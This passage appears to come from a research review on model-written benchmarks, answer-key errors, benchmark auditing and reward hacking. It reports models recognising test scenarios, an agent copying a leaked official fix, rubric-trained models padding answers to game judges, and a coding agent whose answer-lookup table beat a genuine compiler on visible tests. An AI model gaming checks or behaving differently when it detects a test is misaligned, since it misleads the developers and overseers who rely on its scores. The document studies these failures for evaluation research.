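These results do not isolate the effect of recognising a test, because the scenarios changed too. A subtle request is harder to refuse than a blunt one, even for a model that does not recognise the test. The revised conversations also followed their seed instructions less closely, which can also change what is being tested. This drift was worst with GPT-5.5 as the critic, whose advice kept the purpose of the test in view only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Realism still improved on the instructions that the auditor continued to follow, so drift does not explain all of the improvement.

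For coding agents, an add-on called Dish runs the test-taker inside real coding-agent software, which supplies its own system prompt and tools (Meridian Labs, *How Dish Differs from Petri*). Ahlqvist and colleagues found that Dish raised the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%. The rate stayed at 3% or below for the other four models, so they could still identify the test almost every time.

Realism also takes computing that could be used to search for failures. Ahlqvist and colleagues used about the same amount of computing to run longer ordinary audits, with 235 auditor turns instead of 30. Their worst conversations contained more concerning behaviour than the realistic ones did, but were easier to recognise as tests. Longer audits may therefore suit someone looking for a failure to fix, while someone who needs to know how a model behaves when it treats the situation as real has more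 reason to use realistic ones.

Models could get better at recognising tests if test conversations end up in their training data, as Gupta and colleagues warned when they released Bloom. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes doing this deliberately, using Bloom conversations about 20 behaviours to train models to predict how a judge would score them. Bloom can write new scenarios for every run, so a model gains little by memorising old ones, but the model could still learn what a Bloom conversation looks like.

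## Checking whether generated tests are valid

When a model writes test items, some of its reference answers will be wrong. Suppose a share *e* of the answer keys is wrong, so that a correct answer to those items earns nothing. A test-taker with true accuracy *a* then scores about

*a*(1 − *e*)

If the best model in a pool has a true accuracy of 90%, the test's difficulty under AutoBencher's definition should be 0.10. If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, the model scores 85.5% and the difficulty appears to be 0.145. If 30% are wrong, it scores 63% and the difficulty appears to be 0.37. The questions are no harder in the second case, but a program that searches for low accuracy will rank them higher.

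AutoBencher's final ranking offers some protection, because wrong keys also shrink the gaps between models. If they affect all models equally, *J* becomes

novelty + 1 − (1 − *e*)(*a* − 10*s*)

where *a* is the best model's accuracy and *s* is separability, both measured with correct keys. Wrong keys therefore raise *J* whenever *a* is greater than 10*s*. On the averages that Li and colleagues published, this holds in four of the five capability domains. In history, for instance, *a* is 0.56 and 10*s* is 0.42. Only in mathematics, where separability is much higher, would more wrong keys have lowered the objective.

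Human-written tests also have errors in their answer keys. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that after experts and models revised Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, the accuracy of eight leading models rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. On items with a faulty question or answer, it rose by 30 to 40 points. If those items produced the whole gain, they would make up roughly a quarter of the exam. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a lower rate for physics, where 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer.

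### How BenchBench compares proposers

Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, measured how good different models are at writing tests. Their procedure has four steps.

1. A program condenses an existing benchmark into a domain card, which lists its topics, typical terms and requirements for language and images. The four source benchmarks cover computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind (reasoning about what other people think). Versions in English and Chinese, with and without images, bring the total to nine.
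2. Each proposer writes about 300 items from each card. It has quotas for topics, question formats, five levels of difficulty and the share of adversarial items, which target likely mistakes. After each batch, the program works out what is missing and asks for more.
3. Ten test-takers answer the items. Programs mark the answers where they can, and Gemini 2.5 Pro marks the rest, about 22%.
4. A quality judge reads suspect items with their keys and some of the test-takers' answers, and flags any that are ambiguous, badly posed or wrongly keyed. The program drops these, along with items that it cannot score.

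Six proposers wrote items for all nine versions. Two more, which also served as test-takers, wrote items for computer science in English. Together they produced 16,669 items. The checks removed 10.7% of these, leaving 14,893.

In the published counts, the removal rate rose with the difficulty the proposer had declared. The checks removed 4.3% of items at the easiest level, then 6.2%, 10.6%, 16.0% and 19.9% at the hardest. They also removed 18.5% of adversarial items, compared with 8.1% of standard ones. Because the counts cover thousands of items, they are good evidence that asking a model for harder questions produces more broken ones. Some of the rise may have other causes, though. The checks removed only 6.0% of multiple-choice items with one right answer but 24.0% of items that needed a structured answer, and hard items may more often take that form. A quality judge might also reject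 sound questions because it can't solve them.

#### Discrimination and the ranking of proposers

Zheng and colleagues measured an item's discrimination by correlating test-takers' marks on it (1 for right, 0 for wrong) with their scores on the rest of the test. Suppose ten test-takers have evenly spaced scores on the rest. An item that only the top five get right has a discrimination of 0.87. An item that only the best test-taker gets wrong has a discrimination of −0.52, which is a warning sign because a strong model may have answered correctly and been marked wrong because the answer key is wrong.

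The table shows the averages for the six main proposers. Discrimination covers only surviving items that programs could mark.

| Proposer | Items removed | Mean discrimination | Items with negative discrimination | Test-takers' mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 7.0% | 82.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 7.8% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 9.5% | 81.2% |
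| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 8.8% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 9.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 | 12.3% | 80.8% |

Across these six proposers, the removal rate and mean discrimination have a correlation of −0.62. Zheng and colleagues conclude that many tests look hard because they are invalid or ambiguous. This may well be true, but six proposers are weak evidence for it. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.95 to 0.39, and without GPT-5 mini the correlation is only about −0.15. The paper's table of these results also lists 5,137 surviving items instead of 14,893, without explanation, so the averages may cover only part of the data.

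The same problem affects the paper's finding that designing tests is a different skill from answering them. The paper scores each proposer on a quality index that rewards discrimination and penalises removed items and items with negative discrimination. The index had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the models' accuracy as test-takers. But only six models both proposed and answered tests in every version, and with six models, a rank correlation below about 0.89 could easily arise by chance, so the two skills could be closely related or quite separate.

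A proposer's quality also varied by subject and language. Qwen3 Next came last overall but first for computer science in Chinese, with a discrimination of 0.434. The checks removed 6.4% of Llama 4 Maverick's computer science items in English and 23.9% in Chinese. All six proposers are 2025 models, so their removal rates are a poor guide to those of the best current models.

#### The human audit

Two people also checked a sample of 150 items, and both completed their labels for 146. At least one of them found a fatal flaw in five items (3.4%). They agreed on 97.3% of the 146 items and disagreed on four, so both found a fatal flaw in only one. The high agreement therefore comes almost entirely from items that neither flagged. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.32, where 1 is perfect. For their 1-to-5 ratings of whether the key was correct, alpha was 0.02, almost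 no better than chance.

The auditors found fewer flaws than the automatic checks, which had removed about one item in ten. The two figures measure different things, since an item can be impossible for a program to score without having a fatal flaw. The checks may also have removed sound items, or the auditors may have missed errors in subjects they did not know well.

### Family bias

A model might do better on items written by models from the same developer. Zheng and colleagues measured this by comparing each model family's accuracy on its own items with its accuracy on other families' items. For computer science in English, the GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on their own family's items, while Qwen scored 3.1 points lower and Claude 9.1 points lower.

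These gaps partly reflect how hard each family's items were for everyone. The whole panel scored about 4 points lower on Qwen's items than on the other sets, which is enough to explain Qwen's deficit. GPT's items were about 1.5 points easier than the others, which explains more than half of its advantage. Claude's items were about 3 points harder. Adjusting for that still leaves Claude with a deficit of about 6 points, but this figure comes from one Claude model answering 243 items.

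In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) used a better measure. They divided a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test, which largely cancels out the test's difficulty. They then compared this ratio on tests the model had written with its ratio on human-written tests. Across seven models, the ratio averaged 0.103 higher on the models' own tests in mathematics and 0.058 higher in language understanding. If the reference models average 60% accuracy, the mathematics difference is about 6 percentage points.

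Yuan and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time to find the cause. In one experiment, they kept the human-written questions and had the model supply the answer keys. In others, the model reworded the questions or chose what to ask. Wrong keys had the largest effect, accounting for 67% of the three effects combined in mathematics and 80% in language understanding.

This happens because a model tends to make the same mistake when it writes the key and when it answers the question. Suppose two models each have a true accuracy of 90%, and the first writes the keys. If it repeats every mistake, it matches all of its own keys and scores 100%. The second, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, scores 81% by the formula above. Wrong keys can therefore make the test look harder and also change which model scores highest.

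Yuan and colleagues reduced the bias by showing the model writing the test other models' answers before it chose the answer key. Together with other changes, such as having different models reword the questions, this brought the bias close to zero and raised the correlation between scores on the generated tests and on human-made ones from 0.655 to 0.833.

Weak writing ability can add to the bias. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) reports that translation tests favoured the models that wrote them most when those models had to write the source text in a language they knew poorly. In those languages, they used narrow, repetitive patterns that suited them as translators.

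AutoBencher may have avoided much of this problem. Li and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 Turbo on tests that GPT-4 Turbo had written, and that the two model families ranked in the same order when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an economics test. Privileged information is a plausible reason, since the answer keys come from an article or a program instead of the memory of the model writing the test.

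### Correct items that miss their description

An item can have the right answer key and still not belong in its test. AutoBencher's die and coin question is listed under "probability of two dependent events", but its events are independent. The other published sample for that topic has the same fault. It asks for the chance of picking an odd number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and then a number divisible by 2 from 2, 4, 6 and 8. The answer is 1, since every number in each set qualifies.

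A question about dependent events might ask for the chance of drawing two red cards from a full pack without putting the first one back. The answer is 26/52 × 25/51, or about 0.245. Someone who ignores the dependence would multiply 1/2 by 1/2 and get 0.25. AutoBencher's two questions can't expose this mistake, because multiplying the separate probabilities gives the right answer to both.

Most checks don't detect questions on the wrong topic. The program that computes the answer key is correct, so checking the answer finds no error. AutoBencher's 3% error rate for mathematics counts only wrong answers. Such an item may also have good discrimination if models that are strong at probability in general tend to get it right. BenchBench's topic quotas don't catch the fault either, because the proposer labels the topic of its own items, and a mislabelled item still counts towards the quota.

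Someone has to check that each question matches its description, and a model can do much of this work. ArenaBencher includes such a check, although it compares each item with the model's own account of what the original item tested. A mismatch is easy to overlook because the scores look normal. A developer who saw a high score on mismatched questions would think the model understood dependent events, and might stop working on that topic.

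### Auditing tasks with an agent

When a task includes a whole software environment, a checker has to read code and test files as well as the question and answer key. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used a system of agents called Auto Benchmark Audit to do this work. The first agent downloads a benchmark and writes a program that lists the instructions, reference answer, tests and environment for each task. A second agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in the main study, opens the files and compares the instructions given to the test-taker with the requirements in the tests.

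This auditor looks for faults in the instructions, the environment and the evaluation. To decide how serious a fault is, it estimates whether most of five experienced developers would produce a solution that passes if given only the instructions. A fault is minor if developers could overcome it with some extra work, and major if even expert developers could not. The auditor has to cite the files that support each finding and suggest a repair.

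One task in Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, requires an agent to run Windows 3.11 in an emulator and let other programs control its keyboard. The test checks for the control channel at only one file path, which isn't in the instructions. An agent that put the channel anywhere else would fail despite following the instructions.

Wang and colleagues ran the audit on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. They reported at least one major fault in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%. Major faults were least common in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%) and most common in safety (42.2%). They reported major faults in 137 of 500 questions (27%) from Humanity's Last Exam, close to the rate of roughly a quarter that the revised version suggests.

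#### How reliable the findings are

People reviewed 56 of the major findings and confirmed 73% fully and 91% at least partly. On SWE-bench Verified, where the auditor had also read records of agents attempting the tasks, the figures for another 25 findings were 92% and 96%.

These samples all came from 12 well-known benchmarks, so the overall 25.7% is less certain. The audit reported major faults in 115 of 116 tasks in PrefCleanBench and 197 of 200 in BenchmarkCards. Either these benchmarks are nearly useless or the first agent misunderstood what counted as a task, and the human review isn't enough to determine which.

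The audit also misses faults, so a task that passes it may still be broken. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had separately prepared repairs for 21 faults. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the auditor, the system found 14 of them and partly identified three more. It also found some faults that the maintainers had not addressed.

Auditing a test with an agent costs about $0.60 per task, or $300 for 500 questions. AutoBencher's run cost about $15 to produce a test of up to that size. The two systems used different models at different times, but checking a test with an agent can cost many times more than writing it.

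#### What happens to scores without the flagged tasks

When Wang and colleagues removed the flagged tasks, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. These gains depend on how strictly the tasks are filtered. The table shows the scores of the leading system on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | All tasks | Without major faults | Without major or minor faults |
|---|---|---|---|
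| SWE-bench Verified | 79.2% | 84.1% | 90.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 82.2% | 87.7% | 90.8% |

Much of the increase therefore comes from tasks with only minor faults, which the audit defines as still solvable by a competent developer. Removing them may also remove some tasks that are hard but fair. On SWE-bench Verified, removing only the tasks with major faults left rankings fairly stable, with most systems moving by no more than two places. Removing the tasks with minor faults as well moved some systems by as many as eight places, though the top three stayed the same.

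Removing any group of tasks that agents often fail will raise the average score, whether or not the tasks are faulty. The auditor in these comparisons had seen which attempts failed, so it might have flagged tasks because agents failed them. Wang and colleagues tested for this and found that it also flagged many tasks that agents had passed. Its flags therefore didn't depend only on failure, but the flagged tasks must still have been harder than average, because removing them raised the scores. Repairing those tasks and rerunning the agents would show how much of the difficulty came from the faults.

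### What transcripts reveal

Some faults appear only when an agent attempts a task. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, July 2026) tested model-based scanners that read the full record of an attempt. Each scanner looks for one kind of fault and rates it from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a clear fault that affects whether the agent passes).

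The scanners found serious faults in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. One task required the agent to run three programs and report the labels in the resulting plot, but the agent read the labels in the plotting program's code without running all three. Other tasks marked "light blue" wrong when the expected answer was "blue", or let agents guess that a p-value was "<0.05". In SWE-bench Verified, an agent found the official fix in the project's history and copied it, including the comments.

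An over-strict answer format or a wrong answer key can lower scores, while a leaked answer can raise them. A search for difficult tests will therefore tend to keep tests with over-strict formats and exclude those with leaked answers.

To check the scanners, five people reviewed 742 judgements on the final set of transcripts. The table compares two models as scanners. A rating of 2 or 3 counts as a reported fault, and "Confirmed" is the estimated share of reports the reviewers agreed with.

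| Fault | F1, GPT-5.4 | F1, Sonnet 4.6 | Confirmed, GPT-5.4 | Confirmed, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can reach the answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 39% | 62% |
| Answer format is ambiguous | 0.30 | 0.37 | 37% | 31% |
| Answer is easy to guess | 0.74 | 0.54 | 62% | 69% |
| Tools fail | 0.27 | 0.14 | 16% | 12% |

The scanners were useful for choosing which transcripts people should read, but not for estimating how common faults are. More than four in five reports of tool failure were false alarms. Even these results may overstate the scanners' accuracy, because the reviewers could see the scanners' ratings before giving their own. But Mohl and colleagues did little to tune the scanners, and they think people probably missed some real faults too.

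Many mistakes came from a lack of information about how the benchmark worked. CORE-Bench deliberately leaves out software packages so that agents have to install them, but GPT-5.4 often reported this as a tool failure. In a customer-service benchmark, it mistook the simulated customer's messages for leaked information. Scanners also can't detect faults outside the transcript, such as an error in the scoring program. They therefore complement Auto Benchmark Audit, which can read the scoring program but, in its basic mode, has no access to what agents do.

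Faults were easier to find when the agent tried to cheat, since an honest agent may never use an available shortcut. Mohl and colleagues therefore suggest testing a benchmark before release with agents that deliberately look for ways to cheat.

### Models checking tests that models wrote

Neither the audit nor the transcript study separately measured how well its checks work on tests written by models. The results on family bias are a reason for caution, because a model that makes a mistake when writing an answer key may repeat it when checking the key.

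A model that checks answer keys is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote them. Suppose a test of 2,000 items has 100 wrong keys. A checker that catches 80% of them leaves 20, or 1% of the test. But if 60 of the 100 come from mistakes the checker shares, and it catches none of those and 80% of the rest, 68 wrong keys remain, or 3.4%. Using a checker from another developer helps only if its mistakes are different. In BenchBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro marked open-ended answers to questions from all the proposers, including Gemini 2.5 Flash.

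A check can also work as intended and miss a fault it wasn't designed to find. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gives an example from multiple-choice law questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote new wrong options for 113 questions, and a second model confirmed that each option was wrong. When Sonnet then saw the options without the question, it chose the right answer 38.1% of the time, compared with 27.4% for the human-written options. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance, but confirming that the new options were wrong clearly did not stop the right one from standing out.

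Wang and colleagues left out benchmarks of evaluation methods because auditing them with another evaluation method would be circular. Using a model to check model-written tests is less circular when the checker has evidence that did not come from the model that wrote the test. The checker could run a program that computes the answer, look the answer up in a reliable document, or read a transcript that shows an agent copying a solution. A second model's opinion is weaker evidence, especially about questions at the limit of what both models can do, which a search for difficult questions tends to select.

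Models can also help by finding doubtful items for people to decide on. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly and had the answers checked against the original exams. The check found two wrong answer keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school exam. The other flagged questions were hard, or depended on an image or on another question, so deleting every flagged question would have removed sound items too. The method would miss a wrong key that several models agreed with.

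## How automatically designed metrics get gamed

Goodhart's law can undermine an automatically designed test by three routes.

The search for new tests can exploit its own objective by keeping tests that score well because of a fault, such as a wrong answer key that makes an easy question look hard. The model being tested can learn to exploit the scorer's errors, because training strengthens whatever earns a reward. If a judge gives credit for naming the right drug at any dose, the model will learn to name drugs but not to get doses right. A developer can also tune a system for the published score, for example by trying ten training recipes and releasing the resulting model that does best on a leaderboard.

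Metrics can be gamed by any of these routes without intent, though some cheating is deliberate. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) recalls that Volkswagen's cars switched to a low-pollution mode in laboratory tests and emitted about 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Engineers had to design that switch, but a search or a training run can get a similar result by keeping what scores well.

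When the search objective is difficulty, benchmark makers commonly keep only the items a frontier model gets wrong, which can exaggerate later progress. Suppose the model answers 70% of the candidate items correctly. It then scores 0% on the 30% that are kept. As the blogger shash42 points out in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, a new model with the same ability would be expected to score 70% on those items if the two models' errors were independent. The benchmark would show a 70-point gain with no improvement in ability. Real models tend to miss the same items, so the gain would be smaller, but part of it would still be due to chance.

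Models that learn to write tests can have a similar problem. If a model is rewarded when programs fail its tests, it can earn the reward by writing a test that no program could pass. *HarnessLLM* (2025) prevents this by giving the full reward only when a known-correct program passes the test and a buggy one fails it.

### Selecting the best of 40 candidates

Suppose a search produces 40 candidate benchmarks, and the proxy for each is its true quality plus an independent error. Let quality and error both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 40 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected proxy score is

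2.16 × 1.41 = 3.05

A formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the expected true quality of a candidate with that score:

expected quality = proxy score × *V*(quality) / (*V*(quality) + *V*(error))

where *V* is the variance. With equal variances, half of the winner's lead is real and half is error, or about 1.53 each. Someone who could see true quality would have picked a benchmark at 2.16. A longer search doesn't change the proportions. With 1,000 candidates the winner's expected score rises to about 4.58, and half of that is still error.

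AutoBencher's fresh questions for the winning topic remove the error that came from the first sample, but not error that recurs in every sample, such as a judge's preference for long answers or the tendency of AI reviewers to favour AI-written papers. If half of the error variance comes from sampling and half is systematic, the winner's 3.05 consists of 1.53 of quality, 0.76 of sampling error and 0.76 of systematic error. With new questions, its expected score falls to 2.29, but a third of that is still systematic error, which regenerating the questions again would not reduce.

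Systematic errors are also the ones a model can learn during training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied code test suites that accept the same wrong programs every time, so training repeatedly rewards those programs. A quick check of the suites before training predicted fairly well where this would happen (rank correlation 0.80), so developers can repair the worst suites first.

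### Overoptimisation curves

In the selection example, more searching always raises the winner's expected quality, even though the proxy overstates it. Training, however, can lower the true measure.

Gao and colleagues measured this for reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a large reward model played the part of the human raters and supplied the "gold" scores. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, optimised a language model against each proxy, and recorded what happened to the gold score. They used two methods. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The gold score *R* followed these curves:

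Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Here *R* is 0 for the starting model. The distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. *α* sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and *β* sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the proxy and the method.

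For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). If *α* were 1 and *β* were 0.2, it would peak at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. Choosing among more answers than that would lower the gold score, although the proxy score would keep rising.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and confirmed that it held for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data reduced overoptimization. The curves describe how the proxy model's scores diverge from the gold model's, so they apply to human ratings only to the extent that the gold model rates answers as people do. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

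### Training against model-written rubrics

Many developers now use rubrics to train models on open-ended questions. A rubric lists weighted criteria, such as "mentions the maximum daily dose", for answers to one question. A judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Two 2026 studies from the data company Scale AI tested what happens when a pipeline of models writes the rubrics and a model applies them.

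In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each set of prompts, they trained one version with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

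With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria the training judge had newly counted as met were rejected by all three panel members. That share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, showed the same divergence. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge kept improving and reached 0.316, while the share of new credits that the panel rejected stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend.

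Even with the stronger judge, the panel's preference depended on whether it used rubrics. It preferred the trained medical model to the original on 85.8% of prompts with rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. This is probably because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, while only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. A model can raise such a score by adding facts and disclaimers.

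The evidence for this last finding is mixed. HealthBench scores rose during the same run, but HealthBench also gives most of its weight to what an answer contains. Its physician-written rubrics may therefore have the same fault, so the rise doesn't establish which comparison was right. The panel agreed reasonably well with human experts on individual criteria, but its overall comparisons relied only on models. Each configuration was also trained only once.

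*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) repeated the test with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini again supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the same answers to questions from a separate benchmark. In medicine, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46%.

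The medical score fell by only about 3 points, so the science result is better evidence of real damage. A judge that was always too harsh could not have caused either decline, because it would have lowered every score equally. A judge that became harsher as the answers changed in style could have caused both, but the answers support the researchers' interpretation. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

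Another way to rule out a mistaken judge is to introduce a bias deliberately. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combined a sound judge with one that favoured self-praising answers. Because the researchers knew the bias in advance, they could watch the model exploit it during training.

### Selecting programs by their test scores

Selection can have the same effect even when nobody trains the model. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built 30 pieces of software, from a small data parser to an operating system, using a written specification and visible tests. The visible tests checked features one at a time, while hidden tests combined them in ways the specification also required.

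One task was to build a C compiler. During one run, an agent wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It also wrote a 2,900-line table that matched the visible test programs to stored answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program keeps the candidate with the highest score on the visible tests, so it kept the table.

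Such blatant exploits were rare. More often, the agents built features that worked on their own but failed when combined. One database passed all of its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because its grouping function could not find columns that its joining function had added. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only a modest part of the variation.

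Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. Combinations of features are harder to get right than single features, so an honest programmer's first version would also show a gap. The compiler is clearer evidence of reward hacking, since the search rejected a more genuine program that was available.

An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, used different measures of success. Agents sped up small programs for graphics processors, which the researchers then put into real training jobs. In 73.8% of cases, the program ran faster by itself but did not make the job any faster. The gap between the share of tasks with an apparent gain and the share with a real one grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Some of the isolated gains may have been genuine but too small to affect a whole training job, which would make them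 useless to the buyer but not deceptive.

### A case where generated tests held up

Model-written tests can be a good training signal. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter model to write tests for programs. They then trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for 150 steps with those tests as the only reward. The larger model's coding improved about as much as when they trained it on tests with trusted answers.

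This experiment differed from the rubric studies in several ways. A computer ran each program against each test, so no judge could mistake a partial answer for a complete one. The test-writer had also learned from trusted tests. During its training, the researchers treated a program as correct only if it passed all the trusted tests, and rewarded the test-writer for tests that correct programs passed and wrong programs failed. The average advantage of a correct program over a wrong one on each generated test is

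*μ* = *p*(1 − *a*) − (1 − *p*)*b*

where *p* is the share of generated tests that are correct, *a* is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and *b* is the chance that it passes a faulty one. The researchers assume that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every faulty one. In an experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, their reward brought *a* down to 36.5% and *b* to 9.1%, compared with 42.2% and 14.7% when they rewarded only tests that correct programs passed. If 80% of the tests were correct, *μ* would be about 0.49.

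Adding tests makes a correct program more likely to beat a wrong one when *μ* is above zero, and less likely when *μ* is below zero. *μ* could fall below zero on yes-or-no problems, where a wrong program often agrees with a faulty test by chance. If *p* were 30% and *a* and *b* were both 50%, *μ* would be −0.2. The result assumes that the tests' errors are independent, so a thousand tests that share one misunderstanding are no better than one.

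The short training may also have helped. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the decline began only around step 240. The two experiments used different tasks and models, so their step counts aren't directly comparable, but 150 steps are too few to establish that the generated tests would have remained reliable in much longer training.

### Hidden tests

Hidden tests revealed that the supposed compiler was a table, but they work only as long as nobody selects systems by their hidden scores. Gal notes that a developer can overfit to a private test set by learning only whether each new attempt did better than the one before. Suppose a developer submits 40 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 70%, to a hidden test of 400 items. If the versions' errors are independent, the best one will score about 75% on average, even though nobody has seen a question or improved the model.

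In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues point out another way questions can leak. Anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet has to send it the questions, and the company can keep them. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a test for errors or for bias towards a paying client. They recommend hiding the questions, answers and scoring thresholds while publishing what the test measures and the evidence that it measures this, as the SAT, an American college admissions exam, does. But publishing the design makes it easier for developers to generate practice items, as may have happened with the first two ARC benchmarks.

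### Rotating what earns a reward

A model has less chance to exploit a faulty criterion if that criterion doesn't always count. Yang and colleagues tried this by dropping a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They scored all answers to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, so the scores remained comparable. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for Qwen3-8B.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
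|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were missing at each step, compared with 21.5 points when all counted. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

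Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria both reward a tidy summary, dropping each with 50% probability removes that reward only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together removes it half the time, and this worked better in both subjects and at every model size. But if the judge makes the same mistake on every criterion, the model can still learn to exploit it, because rotation changes only which criteria count.

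### Adding judges

A criterion is harder to game when several judges must agree that it has been met, provided that the judges make different mistakes. If three judges each wrongly accepted 10% of unmet criteria and their errors were independent, all three would accept only 0.1%. If all three shared half of those errors, they would all accept at least 5%.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. This is a reason to expect judges to share errors. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. A larger panel also can't fix an incomplete rubric. When the three frontier judges followed one, together they still preferred the longer, less accurate medical answers.

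Since the panel of three frontier judges is expensive to run, Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a cheaper way to tell when to stop training. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write those answers without the rubric. This gap usually narrows as the model learns to write that way without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's peak score, so a developer could have stopped at about the right time without the panel. This method would not catch faults in the rubric, because the panel's score depends on the rubric too.

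### Widening coverage

A test that covers more of the target leaves fewer ways to game it. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden test scores fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task. It grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. The database result is less impressive than it looks because that task had only 11 hidden tests, each worth about 9 points. Zhang found that replacing faulty test suites with much larger ones removed the score inflation but did little to improve the models' coding ability.

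New tests can also be faulty. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) had a model write tests to block known exploits, then ran them on correct solutions. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the correct solution. A model judge could not replace running the tests, because when it said a test would block an exploit, it was right in 31 of the 61 cases the researchers could check. *RubricArmor* (2026) fixes defects in rubrics before training starts.

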